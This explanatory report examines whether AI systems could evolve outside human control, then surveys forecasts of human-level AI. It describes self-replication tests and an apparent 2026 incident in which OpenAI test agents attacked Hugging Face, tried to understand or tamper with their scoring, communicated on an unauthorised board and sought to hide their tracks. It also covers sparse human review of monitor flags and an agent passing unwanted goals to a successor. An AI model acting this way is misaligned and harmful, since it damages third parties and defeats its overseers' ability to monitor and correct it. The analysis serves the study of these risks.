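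Computer viruses have not evolved into anything more intelligent. Boudry and Friederich explain that most have no source of variation, because copies are exact and people write the new versions. Some viruses alter their own code, but usually only to disguise themselves while they go on doing the same thing. Defenders delete the viruses they recognise, which is a form of selection, but no useful changes build up from copy to copy.

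Boudry calls computer viruses the closest existing comparison to feral AI, and their history is evidence that copying alone does not lead to evolution. That history is less informative about future AI, because a language model can often alter code without breaking it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a suggestion that such a model could predict which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides them. However, a virus can be tiny, while the most capable AI models need large amounts of expensive hardware, which limits where copies can run and makes them easier to find.

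### Tests of self-copying

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents have the abilities they would need to copy themselves. Its *RepliBench* (2025) covers four: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's connection strengths, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of 20. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

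This measure is generous because it allows ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It still considered success in real conditions unlikely. To copy itself, a system must complete every step in sequence, and with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time.

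Pan and colleagues (2025), whom Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves in an experimental setting. Some of the models were small enough to run on a personal computer.

These experiments are evidence against Bodmer's view that machines lack the ability to replicate, at least for software running on computers that people have already built. Bodmer also required machines to keep getting better at replicating, and the tests don't show that. A successful copy is identical to the original, so the process involves heredity but no variation. The scores rose because companies trained more capable models, not because copies that were good at copying left more descendants.

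### Open models and their many breeders

Some developers publish their models' connection strengths, or weights, so that anyone can download these "open-weight" models and train them further. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, to build family trees that place each modified model below the one it came from.

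Models from the same family resembled one another, so there was heredity as well as plenty of variation. But two models modified from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. That pattern would arise if people changed models in similar ways for similar reasons, whereas random mutation wouldn't normally produce it.

Some changes also accumulated without any central plan. People adapted multilingual models into English-only versions, and licences became more permissive, often in violation of the original developer's terms. This partly supports both sides of the dispute. The original developers lost control over what happened to their models, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned, but people chose and made the modifications, as Boudry would expect, and uploaded the models.

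### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's computer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

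The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and then moved to contain them. Mint's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* says that no human attacker was involved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and on a more powerful, unreleased model.

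METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Much of their other activity also concerned the scoring, and Lo and Zhao describe attempts to understand it, fool it or tamper with it. One would expect this of systems that developers had trained to get high scores.

These agents outwitted OpenAI in the third sense, by acting against its wishes, though they didn't avoid correction for long. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the model knew it shouldn't attack Hugging Face, according to *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* analysis. The agents also looked for ways to cover their tracks. According to the same account, other OpenAI agents had got into an abandoned German-language programming wiki in May and looked for ways to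 see test questions in advance. Azhar reports that OpenAI identified six more incidents.

None of this required evolution. OpenAI had trained the models and started the evaluation. Although 700 agents took part in an attack, the reported behaviour doesn't show that agents produced modified versions of themselves or that successful versions left more copies.

The message board is the most likely place to find something closer to evolution. If one agent posts a method and others adopt it with changes, the method has variation and heredity, and methods that work may spread further than the rest. Hendrycks describes the evolution of human ideas in much the same way. To show that this happened, an investigator would have to follow particular methods through several rounds of copying and establish that some spread because of their differences, since the number of messages alone wouldn't show it.

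Measured against the conditions for evolution, the four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Copying without people | Variation | Heredity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most computer viruses | Yes | Little, apart from versions written by people | Yes | Defenders delete the ones they recognise |
| Self-replication tests | Yes, in test conditions | None needed | Yes | None between copies |
| Open-weight models | No | Plenty, mostly deliberate | Yes | People choose what to use and modify |
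| Hugging Face intrusion | Not shown | Not shown across generations | Possibly through messages | Not shown |

### How evolution in the wild would look

To confirm that AI was evolving without human control, an investigator would need samples from several successive generations of copies. The copies would have to come from earlier copies, not from a company's servers or from people downloading a model, and the samples would have to show heredity and selection.

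Suppose a variant's share of the population rose from 1 to 9 per cent in ten generations. Its ratio to all other variants would have risen from about 0.010 to 0.099, growing by roughly 26 per cent per generation. This could be selection, but the variant might also have reached a large, poorly defended network early on by chance. If the same variant rose in several separate networks, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

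If developers kept the ancestry records that Rana and Singh propose, this kind of analysis would be possible for their systems. Nobody would keep such records for a system that had already escaped, so investigators would have to reconstruct its family tree from whatever copies they could capture, as biologists do with viruses. The copies best at avoiding capture would be missing from the sample.

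## Forecasts: whether superhuman capability is too far off to matter

Nobody has yet published a family tree of AI systems evolving in the wild, and ten years ago many AI researchers would have thought it pointless to look for one. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford before working on it at Google and Baidu, gave the best-known statement of their view in 2015, when he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he thought the danger might be hundreds or even thousands of years away and saw no path to it from the software of the time. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He worried more about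 jobs, and he repeated the Mars comparison a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied. None of them expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25, and 25 per cent said never.

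In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why people tend to expect too much of AI too soon. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows a game of frisbee also knows what a frisbee is for and roughly how far it flies. People therefore assume that a program that labels the photograph correctly knows these things too, which it may not. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, still argue along these lines. They think the models don't understand the world and that making them bigger won't change that.

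In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent said the same of superintelligence. But 66 per cent also said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must have given both AGI answers, since the two shares add up to more than 118 per cent, so evidently a researcher can think that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon.

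The comparison with Mars works only if the danger is distant, if people will see it coming, and if work done now would be wasted.

### Early work and late warnings

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so that answer didn't imply a lack of concern. Two advocates of safety research had made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start the safety research anyway because they thought it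 would take several decades.

This is a better answer to Etzioni than to Ng, who complained that he didn't know what to work on. That was fair in 2015. Nobody could usefully have tested whether a language model could copy itself to another computer, because language models then could barely write a coherent paragraph. Some early safety work probably concerned machines that nobody went on to build. Ng's complaint is much weaker now that institutes regularly run such tests.

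People on Mars would also notice the crowding as it got worse. Russell and Dafoe's counterexample is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that a field's leading figure may have no idea what is about to happen, though one mistake doesn't prove much, since experts have also promised many breakthroughs that never came.

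Even AI companies can be slow to notice what is happening in their own operations. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own research until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). OpenAI took a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. People also see very little of what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work per week, and that people read about 50 of them.

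Still, the intrusion was a warning that came before any catastrophe. The assumption that people will be warned has held up better than the assumption that they will be warned in time to act.

### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50 per cent, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the combined answers:

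| Survey | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in the eight years between the first survey and the last. Part of the change may be due to who was surveyed. The biggest jump came in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting researchers who had published in any of six venues instead of two. But it used the same six venues in 2024, and the forecast date still moved five years earlier.

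In the same survey, researchers gave 2098 as the year when machines could probably do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and this date should be close to the 2042 forecast for tasks. It is 56 years later, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. The forecast depends on how the question is worded, so neither date alone is good evidence that the danger is near or far away.

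The sample is another limitation. Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

The researchers also gave a median chance of 10 per cent that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to an earlier round of the survey because he thought asking the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. The wording may have inflated the figure, but the answers confirm Russell's point that people can expect the capability to be decades away and still take the danger seriously.

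The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. It counts a system as AGI only if the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. By this definition, a system that was mediocre at auditing would not be AGI, even if it were better than every living programmer and mathematician at their own work.

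The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, on the same condition. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition, at least roughly:

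- 20 per cent by 2039
- 40 per cent by 2050
- 60 per cent by 2065

The headline year of 2050 therefore overstates the panel's confidence. These numbers still don't justify delaying preparation. Preparation that began in 2026 and took 20 years would finish in 2046, and the chance of AGI arriving before then would be about one in three.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecasts what its members will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will happen. The institute had to correct an earlier report because of this kind of confusion, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

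On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter and revise a forecast, and the site scores forecasters once the answer is known. Scoring rewards care, but it requires a question that somebody can settle. The criteria for one Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI are far below superhuman capability. A system must be able to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game.

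Much of the disagreement about dates is really about such definitions and about who answers:

| Who answered | What has to arrive | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition, if before 2100 | 2050 |
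| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Volunteers in a 2025 forecasting exercise | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who volunteer for such an exercise probably expect faster progress than most, and the organisers describe their timelines as fairly aggressive.

### Extending a trend

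Another way to forecast is to measure progress and assume that it continues. METR gives AI systems software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) explains that METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, and that the trend since 2024 has been much faster. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time at about four months.

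In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 per cent success. A working month is about 160 hours, so reaching it would take

log₂(160 / 3.1) ≈ 5.7 doublings.

At four months per doubling, that would take 23 months, until spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take until autumn 2029. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites similar extrapolations in which AI takes over months-long research projects by mid-2028, and calls them tentative.

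METR's tasks are mostly ones that a computer can score, and few of them are long. The estimates also depend heavily on how reliable the model must be. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes with 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes with 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is nearly eleven times the second, so if both double every four months, the 80 per cent figure trails by about 14 months. Requiring 99 per cent success would lengthen the delay, but nobody has enough long tasks to measure by how much.

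So if the trend holds, unreliability alone is a reason to expect a delay of one year or several. The better reason to expect a long wait is that the trend may stop. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge work by 2034. It suggests that progress may slow near the top of the human range because there are fewer examples to learn from, and it also mentions a possible shortage of computing power from about 2028. The lack of examples bears directly on superhuman capability, though less where a machine can check its own answers. AlphaGo, for example, surpassed the best human players by playing against itself.

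### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI has a long history of premature forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. This record is a good reason to discount new forecasts.

Recent forecasts have often erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a tournament with 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. One bad miss among 172 questions could be a fluke, but the institute's 2026 panel also appears to have guessed too low. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and Claude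 Mythos came within 20 minutes of that before the survey had closed.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have done better lately, though not on everything. The volunteers in the AI Futures Project's exercise were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention. Being right about benchmarks for a year doesn't confirm their median forecast of 2030 for AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, because benchmarks contain the tasks that are easiest to test.

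Ng's observation about translation is still true in a sense, since language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. But he was wrong to think that machines would have to learn from less, as people do, before they could improve much. The models kept improving by training on even more text, and by practising on problems whose answers a program could check.

AI systems now outperform experts on some single tasks. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved on the best known results for some mathematical problems. Open-ended research is harder because it also requires choosing the question and judging whether an answer is worth having. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. It also notes that GPT-6 fails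 some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AI to reach superhuman capability slowly. In 2025 they gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 it would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

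### AI that speeds up AI research

All these dates could be too late if AI accelerates its own development. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research collected the companies' figures. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

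Figures like these exaggerate the effect on progress. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the best model quadrupled their output, and the company thought even that was slightly too high.

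METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Most of that help came from AI assisting researchers, with people still in charge.

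In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it covers only one year at one company. As recently as May, Todd thought it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster. Outsiders can't examine much of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI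 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To meet it, the company must see or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is already close to a doubling, and its confidence interval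 includes 2. But the estimate covers only one year, so any claim that the faster pace will last is still a forecast.

Whether it lasts matters a great deal for the dates. Suppose the experts' median of 2050 means 24 more years of work at the old pace. METR said the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3:

| Speed-up, if it lasts | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 | 2044 |
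| 2 times | 12 | 2038 |
| 3 times | 8 | 2034 |

The experts may already have allowed for some acceleration, in which case the table counts it twice. The speed-up might also grow, or fade as the easy improvements run out. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident about that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of such statements from a company that had just listed its shares, and points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week training delay Amodei announced at the same time. The complaint about the delay is sensible, but METR's findings give some independent support to his claim about the speed of progress, even though most of the evidence is missing.

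Taken together, the forecasts no longer support Ng's "hundreds of years". Many well-informed people still expect a wait of several decades, and that is a reasonable view. But it is hard to justify calling the capability so distant that nobody needs to prepare.

### Evolution is missing from the forecasts

None of these surveys covers evolved intelligence specifically. Respondents predict when machines will reach some level of capability by any method, which gives only an earliest date for reaching it by evolution in an open environment. If directed training produces the first superhuman machine by the forecast date, the forecast will have been right, but Hillis's expectation about evolution may still be wrong.

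The recent gains came from directed training. The time horizons were measured on trained language models, and METR found that Anthropic's research sped up mainly because people were working with such models. Short timelines therefore support the warning's first claim, that a machine can exceed the people who designed it, but give almost no support to its second, that evolution would take it further than design. The enormous amount of computation needed to repeat natural evolution also makes it less likely that evolution would reach superhuman capability first.

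Trained systems could still make evolution happen sooner. An AI system that does research well could run better evolutionary experiments, and a capable model that escaped could start a population that already had abilities evolution would otherwise have to find. In both cases evolution would begin near the level that training had reached, so forecasts about training would help people estimate when to expect it.

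Pistillo and colleagues describe a third possibility, which they call a misalignment cycle. An AI agent with goals its makers don't want could influence the training of its successor, which would inherit those goals and be more capable. This process involves heredity but doesn't require the agent to escape. It becomes evolution only if variants compete and some leave more successors than others, and people currently decide which models to build on.

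Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue against focusing on the date of human-level AI, because the ability to evolve becomes dangerous earlier. They are probably right that harm doesn't require human-level ability. The rabies virus harms its hosts without any intelligence, and the Morris worm disabled computers in 1988. A program could also copy itself, alter the copies and keep them running without outperforming professionals in every occupation. It would need only a few computing skills, and AI is improving especially fast in computing.

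The ability to evolve may not arrive long before human-level AI. AI systems have improved in the AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying because companies trained more capable models, and the same training brings AI closer to human level as the surveys define it. Small models could make evolution possible much earlier, since they can run on ordinary computers and would have many more places to spread, but so far they have fewer of the other skills they would need.

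A panel could directly forecast when an AI system will first keep a population of altered copies running for a month on computers whose owners never agreed to it. An investigator could confirm that this had happened by examining captured copies, whereas most definitions of AGI provide no clear way to confirm that they have been met.
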